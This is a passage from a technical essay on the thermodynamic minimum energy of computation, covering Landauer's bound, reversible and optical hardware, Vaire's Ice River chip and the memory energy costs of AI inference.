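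Condon and colleagues require a circuit to reset all its non-output wires, including its inputs, to 0 before they count its heat. Without this rule, a circuit can appear to use less energy because it hasn't yet cleared its leftover bits. In the matrix example, separately erasing both input matrices as well as the product would triple the number of bits erased and reduce the factor of 512 to 171.

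A machine that still has the original matrices can avoid erasing even the 2.7 × 10⁸ bits of the product, because it can clear them by running the multiplication backwards. The figure of 512 applies to a machine that does all its arithmetic reversibly but later overwrites the product without using those matrices.

### Avoiding the waste from separate parts

The whole-computation minimum is hard to reach because an ordinary chip consists of many small units that each clear their own data, as Alice did with her copy of Bob's bit. *Above and Beyond the Landauer Bound* (2017) notes that controlling the whole system at once avoids the extra heat, but that designing efficient parts is far easier than optimising everything together. It also shows that a designer can reduce the extra heat by building each part to account for how its bits correlate with the rest of the machine.

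Condon and colleagues designed a sorting circuit that eliminates this waste in their idealised model. It computes the sorted list reversibly beside the original, then erases the original one item at a time, predicting each one from the sorted list and the other items not yet erased. With two random bits, a sorted list of 00 or 11 determines both original bits, so erasing them releases no heat. If the sorted list is 01, the original was either 01 or 10, so erasing one bit releases kT ln 2 of heat and erasing the other releases none. The average is half of kT ln 2, which matches the half bit of information that sorting two bits loses.

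The saving depends on the algorithm as well as the gates. Sorting n distinct numbers in random order loses information in proportion to n log n. Condon and colleagues proved that a standard sorting network releases heat proportional to n log² n on such lists, even with ideal gates. Adding a different network in front to almost sort the list first reduces the total heat to n log n. The combined circuit has more gates than the standard one, but it releases less heat for long enough lists.

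### Linear regression as a worked case

D'Ambrosia and colleagues apply the whole-computation method to one of the simplest learning problems, fitting a straight line through the origin. The data are n pairs (x, y), where y is wx plus random noise, and the computer has to estimate the slope w.

Their accounting convention assumes a machine that works in cycles. It starts blank, loads the data, computes the slope, resets the data and workspace to blank, and outputs the slope. Loading and outputting need no energy in principle, so the minimum heat is the Landauer cost of turning the data into the slope.

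The exact formula for the best slope is ŵ = Σxy / Σx². For a machine that uses it, the minimum heat is

kT ln 2 × [n H(x, y) − H(ŵ)],

where H(x, y) is the entropy of one data point and H(ŵ) is the entropy of the slope. The usual method for neural networks is stochastic gradient descent, which starts from a guess and adjusts it after each small batch of data. With B new points in each batch and τ updates, the minimum is

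kT ln 2 × [τB H(x, y) − H(ŵ)].

The slopes from the intermediate updates cancel out of this formula. Each slope is the output of one update and the input to the next, so its entropy is subtracted once and added once. Since τB is the number of data points used, both formulas amount to the information in the data minus the information in the answer.

D'Ambrosia and colleagues calculated the entropy of a floating-point number. If its values follow a bell curve, the entropy is about p + 2.46 bits, where p is the number of significant bits, and it hardly depends on the width of the curve. A standard 32-bit number has p = 24, so it holds about 26.5 bits. The eight exponent bits account for only about 2.5 of these, because most values fall within a few powers of two. The entropy of a data point is a little less than twice 26.5 bits, since x helps predict y. When the signal and the noise are equally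 strong, it is 52.4 bits.

A thousand such points hold about 52,400 bits, and the slope takes at most 32. The machine must release at least 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, nearly all of it for the data. Doubling the data doubles this minimum but may barely improve the fit. With the exact formula and n points, the average squared error on new data is (n − 1)/(n − 2) times the noise variance. Increasing n from 102 to 1,002 reduces the error from 1.01 to 1.001 times the noise variance and raises the minimum heat about tenfold.

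The exact formula takes about four FLOP per point, two multiplications and two additions, so this machine erases about 13 bits per FLOP. Charging for the whole computation therefore gives a lower ceiling here than assuming one erased bit per FLOP. This happens because the machine uses each data point in only about four FLOP before erasing it, while each number in the matrix example takes part in 4,096 multiply-accumulates. The machine doesn't have to erase the data, and D'Ambrosia and colleagues note that reversible algorithms exist for both ways of fitting the line.

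The entropy formula also refines the matrix example. A bfloat16 number has p = 8, so if the entries of the product are normally distributed, each holds about 10.5 bits instead of 16. The product then holds at most 1.8 × 10⁸ bits, which raises the factor from 512 to about 780.

Under Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to use the fitted line is almost zero. The machine predicts by multiplying a new x by the fixed slope ŵ. Unless the slope is zero, dividing the prediction by ŵ gives back x, so the machine can discard x without losing information. The entropy formula gives a similar result, because x and ŵx both follow bell curves and so have about the same entropy. In practice, rounding loses a little information. With two significant digits and a slope of 1.5, inputs of 6.7, 6.8 and 6.9 all give 10. D'Ambrosia and colleagues expect a larger minimum for models with many parameters,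 whose inputs generally can't be recovered from their outputs.

All these results are minimums for a machine that discards its data. They leave out the heat from erasing intermediate results, which can only add to the total.

### Twelve bits for a token

The opposite mistake is to calculate a computation's minimum energy from the information content of its output alone. Litowitz and colleagues do this when they count 12 bits per token. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can convey at most 16.6 bits per token, and ordinary English carries only 3 to 5. They use 12 as a working figure because, they argue, the model has to evaluate the full range of possible next tokens. They estimate that present systems use 1.8 joules per token, about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules needed to erase 12 bits.

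Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?* presents the result to general readers as "a physical floor on how efficient AI can ever become" and describes the gap as room for hardware to improve.

Counting by the FLOP gives a very different gap. At 10¹² FLOP per token and 10 bits per FLOP, the machine erases 10¹³ bits per token and releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ joules. Present systems are only about 6 × 10⁷ times above that minimum. The table also includes two other counts. The first treats all of the token's arithmetic as matrix products like the one above and assumes the machine erases only the results. The second uses the 500 bits per FLOP implied by the gate count of Hamerly and colleagues.

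| What the machine erases for each token | Bits | Minimum heat (joules) | Present energy use ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bits for the token alone | 12 | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| The results of 4,096-wide matrix products | 2 × 10⁹ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 bits per FLOP | 10¹³ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁷ |
| 500 bits per FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁶ |

Conventional hardware therefore cannot achieve most of the "runway". If each FLOP erases 10 bits, better chips can reduce today's energy use by a factor of at most 6 × 10⁷. Only a machine that stops erasing intermediate results could achieve the remaining factor of 8 × 10¹¹. Litowitz and colleagues do list irreversible logic among the reasons for the gap, along with memory access, data movement, cooling and power conversion.

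Producing a token doesn't have to erase 12 bits, or any, so they are wrong to call their minimum "absolute". Information in the output lowers the Landauer bound instead of raising it. If a model always picks the most likely next token, the prompt and the model's parameters determine that token. A machine that keeps both can write the token into blank memory without losing any information.

If the model picks its tokens at random, the minimum can even be negative. Condon and colleagues explain that a device can turn a known 0 into a random bit by absorbing kT ln 2 of heat from its surroundings, and that it gives the heat back when it erases the bit. The 12-bit figure would be right for a machine that erased a token without using the surrounding text, if all 4,096 possible tokens were equally likely. Tokens of ordinary English are more predictable, so erasing one could release as little heat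 as erasing 3 to 5 random bits.

A machine may also have to erase much more than 12 bits per token. Under D'Ambrosia and colleagues' accounting convention, it clears its inputs after each run. A 1,000-token prompt at 4 bits per token holds 4,000 bits, and if the reply is a single word, the machine erases nearly all of them to produce one or two tokens. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that such comparisons are meaningful only if they specify the system's boundary and what gets reset. It describes limits near Landauer's bound as conceptual yardsticks, far beyond current hardware.

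The count of 10¹³ bits isn't a strict minimum either, because a machine that keeps its inputs can erase far fewer bits, as in the matrix example. The number of FLOP also varies with the model and the text. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) points out that a token is not a unit of computational work. A language model caches intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens, so each new token adds to the work needed for those that follow. The average energy per token depends on the lengths of the prompt and reply, how much earlier work the system reuses, and how the model refers to earlier text. Prices per token can mislead for similar reasons, and the model with the lower listed price can produce a total bill up to 28 times higher.

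Conventional chips can't reach either figure because their gates erase far more than 10 bits per FLOP. To reach 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per token, a machine would have to do all 10¹² FLOP, then clear the rounding errors, the cache and every other intermediate result, all without erasing any information.

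## Computing without erasure: reversible and optical hardware

A machine that erases nothing as it computes can run any program that an ordinary computer can. Yves Lecerf proved this for idealised machines in 1963, and Charles Bennett proved it again ten years later. A ceiling that assumes every operation dissipates at least kT ln 2 therefore applies only to conventional computers, and it is a mistake to present it as a limit on all computers. Frank (2021) includes this qualifier in *Reversible Computing*, writing that the "conventional, non-reversible approach" is nearing hard thermodynamic limits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* measures a program's energy use only by the number of bits it erases, which can range from zero to t × w for t operations on w-bit words.

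### Bennett's construction

A reversible computer needs gates that keep enough information to undo themselves. The Toffoli gate takes three bits a, b and c, and returns a, b and c + ab modulo 2. This is a one-bit multiply-accumulate, and it is reversible because the gate keeps a and b, so ab can be recomputed and subtracted to recover c. The third output is a AND b when c starts at 0, and a NAND b when c starts at 1. NAND gates are enough to build any digital circuit, and replacing ordinary gates with Toffoli gates increases a circuit's size only by a constant factor.

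The difficulty is that such gates leave intermediate results behind. If the machine erases them at the end, it releases the heat it was supposed to avoid. Bennett's method clears them in three stages:

1. **Compute and keep a record.** The machine runs the program forwards and writes into blank memory whatever each step would otherwise have discarded.
2. **Copy the answer.** It adds the answer to a blank register, which loses no information.
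3. **Run backwards.** It undoes every step in reverse order, using the record as it goes. This turns the record back into blank memory and restores the input.

Suppose a machine needs to check whether four bits a, b, c and d are all 1. It computes ab into a blank bit p, cd into q, and pq into r, then copies r into s. Next it adds pq to r again, which resets r to 0 because 1 + 1 wraps around to 0, and clears q and p in the same way. The machine now holds the four inputs, the answer s and three blank bits that it can reuse. It has taken seven steps instead of three, without erasing any information.

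### The price in time and memory

In this form the method takes about twice as long as the original program, and the record grows with every step. A language model that performs 10¹² FLOP per token and saves 10 bits per FLOP would need 1.25 terabytes of blank memory to produce one token. Bennett showed in 1989 how to use far less memory by repeating some of the work.

We can treat the program as a chain of states, each computed from the one before. The machine can clear a state by computing it again and subtracting, but only while it still holds the previous state. Bennett's schedule for a four-step program is as follows.

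| Run | Action | States held besides the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute state 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Compute state 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Clear state 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Compute state 3 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | Compute state 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | Clear state 3 | 2, 4 |
| 7 | Compute state 1 again | 1, 2, 4 |
| 8 | Clear state 2 | 1, 4 |
| 9 | Clear state 1 | 4 |

The machine runs nine steps and never holds more than three states at once. If it kept every state and then cleared them in reverse order, it would run seven steps and hold up to four.

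The saving is small here, but it grows quickly. The schedule splits the program into two halves and treats each half in the same way. A designer can instead split it into k blocks. The machine then runs k blocks forwards and k − 1 backwards to clear the states between them. With n levels of splitting, a program of kⁿ steps takes (2k − 1)ⁿ steps and holds at most n(k − 1) + 1 states. For a program of 1,024 steps, the options include:

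| Schedule | Steps run | Most states held |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every state, then clear | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| 32 blocks of 32 steps | 3,969 | 63 |
| Repeated halving | 59,049 | 11 |

The middle row takes about four times as long as the original program and uses a sixteenth of the first row's storage. The halving schedule takes 58 times as long.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* summarizes the memory overhead of Bennett's 1989 method as quadratic. This follows from the last row. Repeated halving stores about log₂ T states for a program of T steps, and each state takes S bits, the size of the original memory. A memory of S bits has only 2^S possible contents, so a program that finishes can't run for more than 2^S steps. That means log₂ T is at most S, and the total is at most about S². Researchers later found a method that needs hardly any extra memory but can take exponentially longer, and then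 a range of compromises between the two methods.

These overheads apply to converting an arbitrary program without looking at what it does, and according to the paper they are too high to be practical. The paper instead redesigns particular algorithms. For finding the shortest routes between every pair of V towns, a fully reversible version of one standard method needs memory proportional to V³ instead of V². But another method, based on a variant of matrix multiplication, has a partly reversible version that erases about V times fewer bits and takes no more time or memory than the ordinary one, up to constant factors. With a thousand towns, this lowers the minimum energy set by Landauer's bound roughly a thousandfold. Neural networks also suit this approach, because their multiply-accumulates can be reversed without keeping a record if the arithmetic is exact.

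### Circuits that recover their energy

Reversible logic removes the need to erase, but a chip built from it can still waste as much energy as any other. A CMOS circuit stores a bit as charge on a small capacitance C at a voltage V. To write a 1, a transistor connects the capacitance to a supply at a fixed voltage. The supply delivers CV² of energy, half of which is stored while the other half turns to heat in the wires and transistors. To write a 0, the circuit drains the charge to ground, and the stored half is lost as heat too. Frank, in *Introduction to Reversible Computing*, points out that irreversible operations typically lose roughly all of the signal's energy, and that reversible ones can reuse part of it.

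An adiabatic circuit does this by raising the supply voltage gradually, so that the capacitance is never far below it. If the rise takes time t, the current is CV/t. A current I through a resistance R produces heat at the rate I²R, so the total heat is

(CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × (RC/t).

The formula holds when t is much longer than RC, the time the circuit would need to charge on its own. Raising the voltage over 100 RC loses 1% of CV², compared with 50% for an abrupt switch. Doubling the time halves the loss. Lowering the voltage gradually then returns the stored charge to the supply, which must be able to accept it. Designers use a resonator for this, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum.

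Energy recovery and reversible logic depend on each other. To recover charge gradually, the circuit has to start from the voltage already on the capacitance, so the bit's value must still be available to it. If the machine has erased that value, it will sometimes connect a charged capacitance to a supply at zero volts, and the energy is lost at once.

Reversible chips suit work that can be split across many chips, because they use less energy per operation when they run more slowly. A chip at half speed uses half the energy on each operation and does half as many operations per second, so it draws a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the work of one full-speed chip for half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes AI as the most promising application for this reason, and adds that cooler chips could sit closer together, saving space and time moving data.

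Slowing down stops helping at some point because transistors leak. They let a little current through even when they are switched off, and a slower operation leaks for longer. If the switching loss is A/t and leakage drains power P, each operation loses

A/t + Pt.

An adiabatic chip that takes time t per operation uses energy A/t + Pt, where A/t is the switching loss and P is the leakage power. This energy is smallest when t = √(A/P), where it equals 2√(AP), and running the chip more slowly than that uses more energy per operation. With A fixed, engineers have to cut leakage to a quarter to halve the minimum. The formula does not contain kT ln 2, so the minimum depends on the chip's transistors and resonator, and better ones lower it.

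### What test chips have measured

Commercial processors have used partial energy recovery for years. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, AMD's processors from October 2012 used a resonant circuit to distribute the clock signal, which cut overall energy consumption by 24%. Their logic was conventional. Michael Frank and Tom Knight built general-purpose processors with adiabatic circuits at MIT in the 1990s, and Frank later worked on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories.

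Frank is now at Vaire Computing, a London start-up that has produced the most complete recent test of reversible hardware. Its chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic and a resonant power supply on the same piece of silicon. Frank says no earlier chip did this, and that a chip with only one of the two can't reuse a meaningful amount of energy. In an August 2025 test, Ice River used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

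Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives more detailed figures, retelling a report from the trade publication EE Times. The chip uses a 22-nanometre process and handles data at 500 MHz. It achieved an "energy-recovery factor" of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for an array of capacitors, compared with 2 in simulation. The article describes the latter as reclaiming 1.77 times the energy that a conventional circuit would dissipate, but a circuit can't recover more energy than it received. One of its headings also turns 1.77 into "177 Fold". The factor makes sense as the energy an ordinary circuit loses divided by the energy this one loses. On that reading, the adder uses 1/1.41, or 71%, of the usual energy, which agrees with the 30% saving.

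The projections are much higher. Boing Boing (2025), citing a report in IEEE Spectrum, gives 99.97% energy recovery for a future resonator. eeNews Europe reports that Vaire aims to build an AI processor with nearly 4,000 times better energy efficiency.

| Figure | Status | Improvement factor | Share of ordinary energy still used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice River, adder | Measured | 1.41 | 71% |
| Ice River, capacitor array | Measured | 1.77 | 56% |
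| Ice River | Simulated | 2 | 50% |
| Future resonator, 99.97% recovery | Projected | about 3,300 | 0.03% |
| Vaire's goal | Projected | 4,000 | 0.025% |

Readers can easily mistake the simulated figure for a measurement. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that, according to Vaire, initial tests showed its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations, and noted that nobody had independently verified this. The adder later saved 29%. An adder is also far simpler than an AI chip. Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder and chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the team deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised, using only shift registers and adders, because it put most of its effort into the resonator. A second chip is meant to be competitive in performance, power and area.

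According to FirstPrinciples, Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip in 2027 or 2028. Vaire also says it believes all computation will be reversible within 15 years. The company's list of articles, which runs to September 2026, includes no result from its second chip.

### Reasons for doubt

The measured gains are modest, and the obstacles are mostly in engineering. An ordinary chip distributes its clock signal through amplifiers that restore the signal's shape. Those amplifiers would waste the energy that an adiabatic chip is designed to save, so Ice River sends its slowly rising voltages through a passive network, where they weaken and distort over long distances. The planned move from 500 MHz to 1 GHz will make the voltages harder to distribute and shorten the time available for each gradual rise. The designers also had to lay out much of the chip by hand because no automated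 tools exist for this kind of circuit.

Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that adiabatic computing "is a slow process" and will take a long time to become mainstream. Adding chips makes up for the lost speed but raises the cost. A buyer who saves 30% on electricity but needs twice as many chips may well lose money, and a ceiling based on energy alone leaves out the cost of those extra chips.

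Software is another problem. Few programmers will rewrite their programs to be reversible, so Vaire plans to make the chip reversible inside and conventional outside. That will help sales, but a program written for ordinary hardware constantly overwrites its variables, and the chip will have to save the old values, undo the steps that produced them, or erase them.

The effort to develop reversible computing has been small. Sandia National Laboratories complained in slides that the field had received little attention as a practical way forward, though its principles had been known for about 46 years. Clarke, in *Startup Vaire says first reversible computing chip due in a year*, put the company's seed funding at $4 million, which is tiny by the standards of chip development. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, still described a small, seed-funded team in 2026, whose silicon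 was intended as a proof of concept. TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* judged that Ice River was unlikely to convince the operators of large data centres. The low funding may mean that investors have looked and found little promise, or it may explain the slow progress. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, seems to lean towards the second view. He told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but has a challenge ahead.

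These doubts are good reasons to expect that chips will keep erasing bits for the next few years. But they don't make kT ln 2 the minimum energy per operation for chips that don't erase bits, so they matter less for the compute ceiling than they might seem to.

### Multiplying with light

Optical hardware avoids the digital gate count in another way, by multiplying without gates. Hamerly and colleagues compared one optical design with their digital minimum of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules for a 32-bit multiply-accumulate. In the optical design, two beams of light carrying the numbers meet at a pair of detectors, and the resulting current is proportional to the product. Charge from successive products builds up on the detector, which adds the products together. Their simulations predicted that such a device could recognise handwritten digits with as little as 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per multiply-accumulate, one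 sixtieth of the digital figure.

In *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication*, a 2021 preprint, Wang, Ma and colleagues multiplied two numbers by setting the brightness of a light source to one and the transmission of a modulator to the other, so that the light that gets through represents the product. A detector adds up the light from many such products. The network classified handwritten digits with about 90% accuracy using 0.64 detected photons per multiplication, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of optical energy, and with 99% accuracy using 3.2 photons.

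Optical hardware can use less than one photon per multiplication because it reads out only the sum of the products. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, the sum has 784 products, so at 0.64 photons each the detector collects about 500 photons. Photons arrive at random, so the total typically fluctuates by its square root, here 22 photons, or about 4.5%. A neural network can tolerate that much noise if it only has to tell a 3 from an 8.

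The result disproves the claim that every multiplication must use 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. It is weaker evidence than it seems that optical hardware can use less energy than digital hardware, because that figure assumes 32-bit numbers, which the task didn't need. A 4-bit Braun multiplier has 76 gates, and at kT ln 2 per gate its minimum is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the same as the light energy per multiplication in the experiment. That light energy is also 84 times kT ln 2, so the experiment doesn't show a multiplication using less than the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

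Each extra bit of precision in this kind of hardware takes four times as much light, because relative noise falls only with the square root of the number of photons. To get the noise in a sum of 784 products down to one part in 256, a detector would need about 65,000 photons, or 84 per multiplication. Those 84 photons carry 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, ten times the 32-bit digital minimum that the experiment is said to have beaten. Longer sums reduce the energy per multiplication because they spread the same number of photons over more multiplications.

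The optical energy also counts only the light that reaches the detector, not the photons lost on the way or the electricity needed to produce the light. It excludes the energy used by the modulators, the memory that holds the weights, the amplifiers, the conversion of each sum to a digital number, and the ordinary electronics that carry out the network's remaining steps. In the experiment, those parts used far more energy than the light did. Their energy use per multiplication falls as the sums get longer, because a detector needs only one readout per sum.

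### Does a closed cycle restore the bound?

Defenders of a universal ceiling can reply that reversible computers save energy by using up blank memory, and that the energy someone else spent blanking it has not been counted. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* sets out the argument. Suppose a machine copies n bits of information about its surroundings into an n-bit register that starts as all zeros. Copying into blank memory loses no information, so a machine that works slowly enough can do it with arbitrarily little heat. The machine therefore learns n bits for almost no energy, which seems to escape the bound.

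The paper locates the missing cost in the blank register. Someone had to prepare those zeros, and a machine that works in repeated cycles has to prepare them again every time. Its general formula for the heat Q is

Q ≥ kT ln 2 × (new information retained) − T × (increase in the memory's entropy).

When the register fills with n random bits, the two terms on the right are equal and the minimum is zero. Over a full cycle, the memory's entropy returns to its starting value, so the second term is zero. The machine must then release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each new bit it retained.

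This is correct under the paper's assumptions, and it's a useful warning against assuming that blank memory takes no energy to prepare. It also covers measurement, which here means copying. But the formula limits how much new information a machine can retain per joule, and it doesn't include the number of operations. This is because in Bennett's third stage the machine runs its program backwards and returns its workspace to zeros, so it can reuse that workspace for the next run without preparing it again. Only its inputs and the results it keeps use up blank memory.

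One of the paper's own examples, the language model Pythia 1B, shows the size of the difference. Training its roughly one billion parameters on 3 × 10¹¹ tokens took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP and, by the paper's estimate, 7.3 × 10⁹ joules.

| What the machine pays kT ln 2 for | Bits | Minimum heat (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Every parameter, at 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Every token of training text, at 16 bits each | 4.8 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
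| One bit per FLOP | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 5.2 |

A closed cycle justifies energy figures like those in the first two rows. If the developers went through the same text twice before discarding it, the number of FLOP and the figure in the last row would double, but the first two figures would stay the same.

The argument from Landauer's bound does apply to a machine that keeps its records and never runs backwards. Its memory eventually fills up, and then it has to erase a record that has grown with every step. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* notes that using extra memory in place of erasure only delays the loss of bits in a machine of limited size. An advocate of reversible computing therefore also has to account for running the computation backwards.

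The heat released by correcting errors grows with the number of operations. When thermal noise flips a bit at random, the machine's entropy rises, and correcting the error releases that entropy as heat. The amount depends on the error rate. If each operation goes wrong with probability 10⁻¹⁵, it adds about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits of entropy, so the 10¹² FLOP behind one token add 0.05 bits if each counts as one operation. A higher barrier energy makes errors rarer, and an adiabatic circuit can recover most of the energy it puts into the barrier. Running at a finite speed also produces heat that grows with the number of operations, and in today's reversible chips this heat is by far the larger of the two. Neither source of heat has a fixed minimum of kT ln 2 per operation.

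## What memory costs: storing, moving and overwriting bits

A computer stores bits, moves them and eventually overwrites them. Landauer's bound sets a minimum energy only for overwriting, and only when the machine can't recover the old value from what it still holds. Some compute ceilings leave memory out, and people then mistakenly use them as forecasts for real machines, which spend much of their energy fetching data. Others make the opposite error and add kT ln 2 every time a machine reads or sends a bit.

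### Holding a bit

In Landauer's model, a barrier between two hollows keeps the particle in place without using energy. Thermal motion will eventually carry the particle across, but the average wait is roughly t₀ × e^(E/kT), where E is the barrier energy and t₀ is the time between attempts. With an attempt every nanosecond, a barrier of 40 kT holds a bit for about seven years and one of 60 kT for 3.6 billion years. A terabyte has 8 × 10¹² bits that could flip, but raising the barrier to 70 kT is enough to make the expected wait for the first error ten years. The machine can in principle recover the energy it put into the barrier.

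Some memories do need upkeep. DRAM, the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as charge on a leaky capacitor, so the memory controller has to refresh every cell within a fixed period, such as 32 milliseconds (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*).

*Cost of remembering a bit of information* (Chiuchiù, López-Suárez and colleagues, 2017) calculates the minimum heat released by refreshing a stored bit. In its model, the particle's likely positions slowly spread from one hollow towards the other, and each refresh squeezes them back. Squeezing the spread from width σ₁ to width σ₂ releases at least kT ln(σ₁/σ₂) of heat. The researchers tested this formula by squeezing the thermal motion of a tiny magnetic springboard, and the heat approached the minimum as they slowed the squeeze. If the bit is refreshed more often,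 each squeeze can be smaller, and the minimum total heat for a given storage time and error probability falls towards zero.

A real refresh takes time and involves friction, which raises the heat by orders of magnitude. The uncertainty principle also limits how tightly a machine can squeeze the particle, and therefore how long refreshing can preserve a bit. For one micromechanical design, Chiuchiù and colleagues put this limit, which applies to lifetime and not energy, at about two years with a one-in-a-million chance of loss.

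Holding data does require a minimum amount of energy each year if no barrier can keep the noise out and the repair rate is limited. Tanabe (2026) analyses this case in *Thermodynamic limits of information storage under persistent noise*. If noise flips each physical bit once a year on average, and the machine can repair bits at up to ten times that rate, the memory can reliably store at most 0.59 bits of information per physical bit. At a density of 0.5, the repairs release at least 2.6 kT per physical bit per year. Storing a terabyte at that density would take at least 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ joules a year, about seven times the minimum for erasing it once. Tanabe says this minimum doesn't apply to all memory. It also excludes the energy used to work out which bits need repair.

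### Moving and copying a bit

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* uses a full hard drive drifting through space to illustrate that moving data requires no minimum amount of energy. The drive uses no energy however far it travels, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving. Ordinary wires do dissipate energy, and critics reply that the alternatives, light and superconductors, are impractical inside a chip, but this is an engineering objection and does not establish a thermodynamic minimum.

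A signal has to carry energy. *Dynamical Landauer principle (2025)* shows that a channel able to transmit n bits must also be able to transmit about n kT ln 2 of energy. But that energy reaches the receiver, which doesn't have to turn it into heat. Confusing the energy in a signal with the energy lost is a mistake Landauer remembered from the 1950s.

Copying a bit into blank memory has no minimum energy dissipation either. A machine can read the bit into a blank register, use it, and then clear the register by subtracting the original from the copy, as in Bennett's reversible computations.

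Some authors nevertheless state a general minimum. The review *Molecular Electronics* says that sending a unit of information over a noisy channel must dissipate at least kT, citing work by Levitin. *Minimum energy required to copy one bit of information (2010)* derives a minimum for copying similar to Landauer's. These minimums can hold for a particular way of sending signals, but they don't apply to every read.

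Freitas, Harunari and Esposito (2026), in *Thermodynamic efficiency of communication channels*, identify one family of channels that does have a minimum. The sender switches the input suddenly, then holds it until the output has settled, as with an ordinary logic gate. Every such channel dissipates more than kT ln 2 per bit of information sent. For a channel that settles into thermal equilibrium, carries random bits and gets each one wrong with probability ε, their formula gives an average heat per bit of

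½ (1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε) × kT.

This comes to 3.4 kT for an error rate of one in a thousand and 17 kT (25 times kT ln 2) for one in 10¹⁵. Heat is released only when the input changes, so sending the same symbol twice in a row adds none. The formula does not apply if the sender changes the input gradually, as an adiabatic circuit does. Landauer used such gradual changes to argue that communication has no fundamental minimum energy requirement.

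### Overwriting a bit

An ordinary chip overwrites its registers without using any other copy of their contents, so it must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each random bit, even if main memory still holds the value. For a conventional chip that copies each bit into a register and then overwrites it, kT ln 2 per bit read is therefore a fair minimum. It is a mistake to apply the same minimum to machines that could use the original to clear the copy.

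| What the machine does with a random bit | Minimum heat |
|---|---|
| Holds it behind a barrier | None |
| Moves it slowly, or copies it into blank memory | None |
| Overwrites it, using another copy to clear it | None |
| Overwrites it without using another copy | kT ln 2 |

### Erasing a terabyte and reading one

Erasing a terabyte of random bits takes at least 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules at 300 kelvin. Reading a terabyte from today's AI hardware takes over a billion times more energy, even though reading doesn't erase the data.

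Olgun and colleagues measured the memory power of three NVIDIA H200 processors. Their high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked DRAM chips connected by thousands of wires. The memory drew 248 watts while delivering 4.52 terabytes per second, so it used 6.9 picojoules (6.9 × 10⁻¹² joules) per bit. Reading one terabyte therefore takes 0.22 seconds and 55 joules, which is 2.4 billion times Landauer's minimum for erasing the same data.

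| Operation on one terabyte | Energy per bit (picojoules) | Total (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing random bits at Landauer's bound | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reading HBM3E, measured on the H200 | 6.9 | 55 |
| Reading HBM3E, figure quoted in *RPU* | 3.44 | 28 |
| Reading HBM4, modelled | 6.2 to 6.7 | 50 to 54 |

The lower figure for the same generation of memory comes from *RPU (2026)*, a proposal for a specialised AI processor. The H200 measurement divides all of the memory's power by the data rate, including power for standby and refresh, which may explain part of the difference. Olgun and colleagues expect the next generation, HBM4, to use about as much energy per bit at full speed as its predecessor. *RPU* proposes a memory that uses 1.45 picojoules per bit, but each module has far less capacity and each gigabyte costs 1.8 times as much.

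Much of the energy goes into charging and discharging wires. In tests on HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, power rose by 29% when every signal on one set of internal wires flipped with each transfer instead of staying constant. Reading also drew 3.1 times as much current as refreshing. So on this hardware, moving data takes more energy than holding it, though in principle neither has a minimum energy.

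### Weights, caches and updates

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a language model uses nearly all of them for every token unless its design activates only some. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) gives a benchmark for digital hardware running a model with 65 billion weights. Each token takes two FLOP per weight, or 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. At 16 erased bits per FLOP, the minimum is 6 × 10⁻⁹ joules per token, excluding memory.

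Now suppose the weights are stored at 16 bits each in the type of memory the H200 uses. Reading all of them takes 7.1 joules. A company that serves many users can batch their requests and read each weight once per batch, so with 64 users the energy falls to 0.11 joules per token.

Batching doesn't help with the cache of intermediate results, because each user has a different text. If the network has 80 layers and stores two lists of 8,192 numbers per layer for each token, the cache for a 10,000-token text takes up 26 gigabytes. The model reads the whole cache for every new token, and each read takes 1.4 joules. Many newer models store less per token, but their caches also grow with the length of the text.

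| Energy per token (joules) | One user | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 7.1 | 0.11 |
| Reading a 10,000-token cache | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Arithmetic at 10¹² FLOP/J | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Arithmetic at Landauer's bound, 16 bits per FLOP | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

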